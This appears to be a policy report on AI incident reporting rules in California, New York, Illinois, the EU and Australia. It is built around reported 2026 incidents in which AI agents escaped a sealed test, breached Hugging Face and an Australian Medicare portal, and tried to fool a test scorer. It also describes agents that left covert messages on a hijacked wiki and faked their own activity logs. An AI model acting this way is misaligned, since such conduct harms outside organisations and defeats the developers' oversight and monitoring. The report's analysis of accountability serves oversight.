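The investigators also had far too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading.

The findings depended on OpenAI's willingness to give the investigators more access. The agreement initially allowed two days on site, with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice and, on the last visit, supplied 1,196 records chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators say they significantly expanded and revised their report each time.

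The inquiry also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, and in August it still gave this as a main reason. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. This matters to other labs because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack.

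On the excluded subjects, the public has only OpenAI's own account. OpenAI says its monitoring software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running. It also reports that cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. Other labs could learn a great deal from both statements, but the investigators' task did not include checking OpenAI's report, and they did not see it before publication.

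Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted by Kahn, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Kahn concludes that a regulator should be able to compel companies to hand over evidence. The comparison with aviation is fair. The NTSB could blame the FAA for the 2025 collision because the FAA did not set the investigation's questions. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data. Anthropic and AISI have both said they plan to have METR review their incidents, but METR has to negotiate access with each organisation it examines.

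## Incident reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the only American law in force that required AI developers to report dangerous failures of their models. It had applied since January 1. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach, so the announcement that set off Anthropic's search was voluntary. Lawmakers, researchers and OpenAI have since argued about how to change the law.

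### What California requires labs to disclose

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting operations used in any later fine-tuning. It puts most duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

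A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details but must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

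The law largely lets companies decide what these documents contain. It doesn't set a minimum testing period or a level of danger at which a company must stop. But once a company has written a framework, breaking it is a violation, and so is making a materially misleading statement about it.

Two other kinds of information go to the government in confidence. Developers must report certain incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers must also send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal for both. The public can also report incidents there.

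Employees are the remaining source of reports. Developers may not punish "covered employees" for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on the investigation and share the reports with directors every quarter.

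Employees can use the whistleblower channel in California's SB 53 to warn of a danger before anyone is harmed, but few can use it. The channel covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed this group. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* objects that the law leaves it to these employees to warn about specific dangers, because companies don't have to give the state such warnings until harm has occurred. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

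Employees can sue a developer that violates their whistleblower rights, but only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the disclosure rules. These penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones can be penalized for failing to do so.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

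The reporting duty depends partly on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

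A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

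A developer must report such an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use.

The first three kinds require that somebody has already been hurt or that the damage is enormous. A foreign government could therefore steal the weights of a lab's best model, and the lab would not have to tell California until someone was injured. By contrast, all 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data are exposed, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

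### The Hugging Face breach under the definition

The breach does not fit the first three kinds. Nobody was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and no account of the breach mentions stolen weights. Arnold and Llerena (2026) therefore tested it against the fourth in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and wrote within days of OpenAI's announcement.

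They thought one could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but they might have been using every available means, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The outside investigators' report later supplied some of the missing evidence. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

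The deception must also have served to *get around controls or monitoring*. False logs fit this requirement well. The escape from the sealed test fits less well, because the agents used a software flaw, which is closer to breaking in than to deceiving someone.

The clearest disagreement about the law is whether it excludes OpenAI's evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment.

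The remaining element is the *materially increased catastrophic risk*, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to establish. An agent that hacks better could do more damage, but the same is true of most improvements in AI, and they judged a break-in with limited costs and no injuries to be far removed from mass harm. A reasonable reply is that the agents had just done two of the three things in the definition of catastrophic risk by attacking a company without human oversight and evading their developer's control. It is unclear how much a small event of this type raises the chance of a huge one, and a lab is unlikely to settle that in 15 days.

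Because every element must be present, a company that doubts any of them has a reason not to report. Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the order wrong, because a company often has to investigate before it knows whether a model was deceptive or how much risk an incident reveals, and reporting is meant to produce that information.

Cal OES took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports, when there was no public evidence yet of faked logs. In September, a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all cyber incidents at AI companies. The attorney general has opened his own investigation into the hack.

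Anthropic's three incidents would be even harder to fit into the definition. Claude mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, so it is difficult to argue that the model was deceiving Anthropic.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, so there is no record of how officials would have applied it. Wiener was also running for Congress on his AI safety record when he made the claim. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law.

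### How New York and Illinois differ

Arnold and Llerena note that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so the Hugging Face breach would raise the same doubts in New York and Illinois as in California. The states differ mainly in how fast a developer must report, to whom, and who checks its claims.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
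| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Reports go to | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from when the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
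| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | At regular intervals |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Developers pay fees for oversight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Government summary of incidents | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly |

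New York's shorter deadline probably matters less than when the reporting period begins. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California, a lab still investigating could say it had not yet discovered a critical safety incident. New York also allows higher penalties, up to $3 million for each violation after the first.

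The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on July 6. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that no other American jurisdiction requires an independent audit of a lab's safety practices. An auditor may see evidence that companies would leave out of a three-line incident report.

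California and Illinois both require an anonymous internal channel for employees, with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the channel as an Illinois improvement, but California's requirement came first. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, welcomed the shared approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for letting companies write their own frameworks, but it also counts against fixing the list of reportable incidents in a statute, since a narrow list can go out of date as quickly as a safety rule.

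### Whether to widen the trigger

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but on August 21, 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development.

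OpenAI's wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face, as well as some near misses, since it refers to conduct that could cause a breach. But it is limited to harm to third parties, so it might not have covered the earliest warnings, which were the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in May and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

The research organisation GovAI made a broader set of proposals on September 18. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that lawmakers:

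1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. make it easier to trace an agent to its developer
5. specify which data developers must keep
6. try out safe harbours, to encourage early and candid reports
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

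The events of the summer illustrate most of these. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. The investigators could examine only what OpenAI had agreed to show them.

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the government or the public is likely to learn from a report. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures would qualify, and theft of a model or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. They would let an agency adjust the list by regulation, because an event that is surprising this year may be well understood the next. They would also let the agency investigate, since officials often learn which details they need only after the first report.

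The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses should be reported through voluntary channels, because broad reporting duties make serious cases harder to spot and make firms reluctant to share information. It also objects that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, which makes the figures hard to compare, and that short deadlines can force a company to explain an incident before it understands it.

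Whether the Forum's first worry is justified depends on what counts as a reportable event. Labs and METR have documented dozens of incidents, few enough for an office with a small, competent staff to read. NASA handles thousands of aviation reports a month. But a duty to report every run in which an agent tried something forbidden could produce far more reports than anyone could use. It therefore makes sense to define the event carefully, for instance as an agent entering a system that its developer had not authorised it to use. This would also meet the Forum's demand for specific thresholds and categories of harm.

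Lawmakers could cover the Hugging Face breach without including near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, distinguishes near misses from events that caused real harm. The breach harmed an uninvolved company but did not cause death, injury or a billion dollars of damage. The simplest amendment would lower the threshold for reporting actual harm.

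A clearer trigger would also help with deadlines. A lab can establish within three days that its agent entered someone else's server, but it may need weeks to judge whether the agent was deceptive. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller account once the company has dealt with the problem, which largely answers the Forum's objection about premature explanations.

The Forum's point about reluctance to share is stronger, because a developer that examines its records closely will find more that it has to report. Arnold and Llerena recognise a version of this problem. If a duty to report begins with a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum for assessments, a company can avoid the duty by assessing less. A company could do this with California's summaries of internal use, since it has to summarise "any assessment" it makes. However, its framework must describe how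 it assesses such risks, and it has to follow the framework. OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring compulsory, and GovAI's to specify which data developers keep, would make it harder for developers to avoid bad news by not looking for it.

A safe harbour, the usual remedy for the fear of punishment, is the hardest of GovAI's seven proposals to fit to these laws. Aviation separates the agency that receives reports from the one that punishes pilots. Illinois does the opposite and sends incident reports directly to the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). In New York, the office that receives reports must consider passing them on to the attorney general, who can sue. California's SB 53 does not promise leniency for early reports, and a lab that reports late or not at all risks only a modest fine.

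A safe harbour could also be too broad, letting companies escape the consequences of recklessness by reporting it. An AI version could follow aviation's limits by protecting only the prompt disclosure of honest mistakes and still allowing lawsuits from people the company harmed. It would also need to cover the independent investigation that GovAI wants, because a company may fear the investigators' findings more than the report itself.

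There is also a commercial objection. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposal could become a "moat", since large companies can afford monitoring staff more easily than new ones. OpenAI had made much the same argument when it lobbied against state rules the year before. The objection matters less for incident reports, which are cheap to write, than for compulsory monitoring. Lawmakers could limit the monitoring duty to companies above the existing revenue threshold.

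### Who learns what

Even with a perfect reporting trigger, only a small group of officials would receive the information. The table sorts SB 53's disclosures by content and recipient.

| Disclosure | Content | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Safety practices | Everyone |
| Transparency report | Safety practices and some capabilities of released models | Everyone |
| Incident report | Incidents | Cal OES, which may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies |
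| Internal-use summary | Risks, and so some capabilities, of models that may be unreleased | Cal OES staff who need to know |
| Yearly summary of incidents | Anonymous, combined information | The legislature and governor, and probably the public |

California does not include rival labs among the bodies that may receive an incident report, and it exempts the reports from its public records law. On July 20, OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face breach. If the breach had qualified as a reportable incident, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4. Anthropic began its search on July 23 because it had read a public announcement. If OpenAI had told only the state, Anthropic would have had no announcement to prompt that search, and the first official mention available to it would have been in a summary due in 2027.

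The summary would not help labs much either. It cannot reveal trade secrets or anything that would compromise a developer's security, and with so few labs, officials may have to be vague to keep a report anonymous. A rival could not tell from "two incidents of loss of control" what to look for. Anthropic was helped by learning that a model in a sealed test had reached the internet, and officials could pass on that detail without naming the lab. Nothing in the published provisions of the three laws requires them to do so. GovAI's seventh proposal would, and NASA's alerts show that an agency can remove names and still describe the hazard.

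Some secrecy is justified, because an incident report may describe a flaw that attackers could use, and companies will be less candid if competitors can read everything. But these reasons do not justify keeping information from officials who could act on it. Arnold and Llerena criticise rules that restrict what a state can share about internal use, since the federal government takes the lead on national security. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass on incident reports but does not mention internal-use summaries. New York allows its office to send both to other government bodies.

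Public disclosure has the advantage that outsiders can check it. In September, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group could compare OpenAI's commitments with its releases because both were public. Nobody outside the state government can check incident reports this way. At the hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

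Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind this mixture in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Governments need evidence before they can write good rules for AI, but waiting for it is dangerous. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

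California's law does more to collect incident reports than to verify them. Cal OES must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a lab, demand its records or rerun a test. The attorney general can sue, but only after learning of a violation some other way. Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual independent audits of labs' practices, and even these may come long after an incident. Singer and colleagues say California will need to build its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. At least one of them has since joined Cal OES.

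None of the three laws requires labs to disclose their plans to one another or to the public. A lab does not have to announce a large training run or say what would make it pause, unless its framework includes such a commitment. The laws also do not require governments to tell labs what they intend to do with the reports. In terms of the action cycle, the laws create a transparency system and some new information, but they do not ensure that the information reaches a user who can act on it.

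### Changes since the summer

SB 53 seems to have gone unamended over the summer. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when its chances were already doubtful. In mid-September, GovAI still described the reporting threshold as a gap, and in November Singer and colleagues listed fuller reporting of serious incidents as future work.

Newsom's office cited SB 53's procedure for updates when it defended the law. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This yearly review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which kept the Hugging Face breach outside the law. The legislature can still change that definition.

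Nobody outside the government can tell whether any developer has filed an incident report, because no lab has publicly said that it has and the confidentiality rules prevent anyone from requesting the files. The first yearly summary should at least give the number of reports. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that labs had no qualifying incidents or that they had decided their incidents did not qualify. A count of the internal-use summaries would be more informative, because large developers should have filed them regularly since January 2026.

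Congress has considered bills but has not passed a reporting law. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would impose transparency and reporting duties similar to those of California and New York. LawAI reports that it would also create a system of independent audits and authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would run the reporting and audit systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's progress as uncertain. Another bill would go further by requiring companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, according to Merken and Scarcella.

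Federal legislation could also lock in the weakness in the state laws. In June, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the three state laws into federal law and then override the state versions (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Labs would then follow one set of rules and report to a federal body better placed to judge threats to national security. But if Congress copied the states' definition, the Hugging Face breach would not have met the national reporting threshold, and no state could lower it.

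## The EU code of practice and the exchange of information between governments

The attack on Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold, but GovAI notes that OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union (EU). The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American labs. These labs also give the European Commission, the EU's executive, some information that American state laws do not require, including some of their plans.

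An AI agent can also do harm in a country that has no such rules. The government there then depends on a warning from the lab or another government.

### What Europe asks of the most capable models

The Act places its strictest requirements on models with "systemic risk", which roughly means dangers that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

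When a developer knows that it is developing such a model, it must notify the Commission. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains what these duties mean in practice, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The *Safety & Security Chapter* matters most for frontier labs. Its lead drafters expected the duties for systemic risk to cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

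A signatory first writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and describes the precautions each level calls for. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It also promises not to develop, release or use a model unless it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria. As in California, the company must follow the standard it sets.

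By the day of release, the company must also send the AI Office a model report, which contains:

- the reasons why it considers the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the results of the relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each
- the safety and security measures, and the limits of the safety measures
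- reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none
- the techniques it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ

The samples let officials check a lab's summary of its own tests, but they will rarely include unusual behaviour. Five random samples from the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed would have had about a 1 in 4,700 chance of including one of the six runs in which Claude attacked real organisations. Officials can ask for more samples if they have a reason to.

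The last item in the list is a plan disclosure. The framework must contain another, the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, rivals who learn that they are evenly matched abandon their precautions. The AI Office is not in the race, so it can compare several labs' forecasts without causing this. It could also publish a combined forecast that names no lab, though there are so few labs that each might be able to work out the others' figures.

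Model reports have two weaknesses as an early warning. First, officials may have no time to respond before the public gets the model, because a lab can send the report on release day. With the AI Office's consent, it can send a shorter report then and the rest up to 15 business days later. Second, a lab doesn't need to send a report for a model it only uses internally. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. California's summaries of risk from internal use cover such models but are much less detailed.

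### Deadlines for serious incidents

Signatories must report a serious incident to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The code sets the deadline according to the harm.

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
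| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. A company has more time to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack can spread to other systems while officials wait for the report.

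The first report must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and what the company is doing about it. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final version within 60 days. The final version must explain the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. Arnold and Llerena recommended a similar sequence for American laws.

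The code names cyberattacks, which are easier to recognise than deception, so a lab can also tell whether to report without first deciding whether its model was deceptive or whether the event raises the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face breach on July 20. Counting from that date, a report under the code would have been due on July 25, ten days before California's deadline for a qualifying incident.

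However, the breach might fall outside the EU rules for other reasons. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, such as how bad a cybersecurity breach must be. Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and ties the reporting duty to market access.

The code suggests the opposite, because signatories promise to track and report serious incidents over the model's whole life, including development before release. But the code is voluntary and shows companies how to comply with the Act, so it probably cannot extend what the Act punishes. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, so a rule limited to models on the market could still apply if OpenAI was selling that model in the EU at the time. Lawmakers could settle the matter by tying the reporting duty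 to the harm, which was the same for Hugging Face whether or not OpenAI had released the model that broke into its servers.

Signatories don't have to report a near miss by itself, but they may have to include data on it in a report about a serious incident if the two seem connected.

### OpenAI's reports to Brussels

GovAI does not give the date of OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face or the rule under which OpenAI sent it. More is known about OpenAI's report on a dormant German-language wiki. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had occupied the wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Regnier warned that such reports "are not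 just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

The Next Web calls this the first serious incident report since the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, so the notice about Hugging Face was probably earlier or less formal.

The date of the wiki report matters because outside researchers had discovered the agents' messages, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the messages weeks before the company said anything publicly. If OpenAI wrote to Brussels before the researchers published, the Commission had a chance to act on private information; otherwise, it learned about the incident from the news. The report's due date may also be unclear. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm, so none of the code's four deadlines clearly applies.

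The agents' activity was on public pages for two months, but no authority noticed it. The code relies mainly on providers to find their own incidents, but it also asks signatories to check sources beyond their own records, such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell others how to report an incident.

### Signatories, publicity and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese lab is on the list. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reports. Meta and any Chinese lab that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU still have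 to report serious incidents under the Act, but the code's deadlines don't bind them.

The public sees only a little of what the AI Office receives. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code doesn't require them to publish incident reports. Google, for example, signed the code and said nothing publicly about its Gemini cases for seven weeks. It may have told the AI Office, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

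From August 2025 to August 2026, the duties applied but the European Commission could not enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission can demand information, request access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million for each violation in California. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

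The Commission intends to use these powers sparingly. It says it will turn first to "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a company's practices with the company. For companies that have signed the code, it concentrates on whether they keep to it. Labs may speak more freely in a private conversation than under threat of a fine, much as pilots do with NASA. But unlike NASA, the AI Office both receives the reports and has a say in the punishment. The code provides only that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is much weaker than a promise not to punish.

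The AI Office also needs people who can understand what it receives. In 2025, the code's lead drafters recommended that the office's safety unit grow to 100 staff. They worried that nobody had the job of studying where the most advanced models were heading, although the labs would be sending the office forecasts on that subject.

### What the other labs learn

GovAI criticises the EU rules for not requiring independent investigations of incidents and for not requiring developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

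Under the code, a company investigates its own incidents and analyzes their causes. That may not be enough, since the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' main motive. The Commission could investigate, because it can now demand records that OpenAI left out of that inquiry. Its power to demand access to a model that was never on the market is as doubtful as a company's duty to report one.

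The code comes closer to requiring developers to share lessons than GovAI's summary might suggest. A signatory has to update its model report if an incident or near miss involving its own model or a similar model undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The code defines a similar model by its capabilities, its tendencies and the setting in which it operates, regardless of who built it. If Alder discloses that its agent switched off its own monitoring, Birch may therefore have to reconsider whether its own agent is safe and tell the AI Office what it concluded. The code thus commits signatories to a form of mutual adjustment that has no equivalent in American state law.

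Birch's duty, though, depends on the "public and/or private information" that it has, and Alder's report to the AI Office is confidential. The office may pass information to signatories, which must then consider it when they look for risks, but the office doesn't have to pass it on. So if Alder reports only to the office, Birch may not learn of a fault that its own agent may share, and may carry on as before.

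The AI Office already chairs a Signatory Taskforce, set up to help companies apply the code consistently. The office could use the taskforce's meetings to describe an incident without naming the lab, as NASA does in its alerts.

### Routes between governments

The AI Office could also warn other governments. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the Act, under which the Commission and EU member states can exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential. They argue that the United States should want such an agreement, because the AI Office will receive reports from American labs that bear on American security. They think setting up the exchange is worth the effort, since the companies have already done most of the work by writing the reports.

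Article 78(5) permits an exchange of information but does not require one. It also refers to foreign *regulatory authorities*. Britain's AISI may know more about dangerous models than any other government body outside the United States, but it has no regulations to enforce. An agreement with Britain might therefore have to go through another body that passes reports on to AISI.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, provides another route for sharing information. In 2023 the G7 group of large democracies agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima process, and the OECD has since set up a reporting framework for it. Companies that choose to take part answer the same questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. These safety-practice disclosures are public and fairly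 easy to compare, but they can't serve as alerts because companies write them on their own schedule and describe their own conduct.

The OECD also runs an incident monitor, which collects cases from news reports. Its entry on the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is a short AI-written summary with a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry can help researchers count incidents, but a government that wanted to know whether its own systems were at risk would learn no more from it than from the newspapers.

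The OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents could help governments share information, because they can only pool reports that describe events in the same way. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, the European Commission (2025) said it would align incident reporting with the OECD framework wherever possible. The guidance does not cover the most capable general-purpose models, for which the Commission has published a separate reporting template.

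National AI institutes have had a network since 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States, Britain, Australia and the EU, but not China. The network works on how to test models, and its members have run joint tests. It has no duty to warn members about incidents, although AISI's accident in July showed that an institute can need such warnings as much as testing methods.

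### Ninety-two days in Australia

No Australian law required OpenAI to report the breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. In November 2026 the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

OpenAI was using an agent internally, without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

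| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff notice the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

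OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 days. It found the breach while reviewing past records of "billions" of test and training runs, which suggests that nothing raised an alarm at the time. A duty to report could not have shortened this part of the delay, but mandatory monitoring might have.

For at least the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach but did not tell the Australian government. The code's five-day limit for reporting cyberattacks would have expired on August 17. A lab that follows the code reports to the AI Office in Brussels, and the reporting commitment does not require it to tell the victim or the victim's government. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach in time, Australia would have had to rely on the AI Office to pass the report on. OpenAI could have sent Australia a two-line notice in August and the evidence later, though it may have wanted to finish checking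 before it alarmed a government. Its email said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

The last nine days of the delay were inside the Australian government. OpenAI had written to an address where the public can report security flaws. Its email described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified, and Services Australia treated it as one. Staff confirmed the flaw, began to repair it and told their managers. These steps were sensible for an ordinary software fault, but it was September 19 before the news reached the officials responsible for dealing with an AI agent breaking into a government computer.

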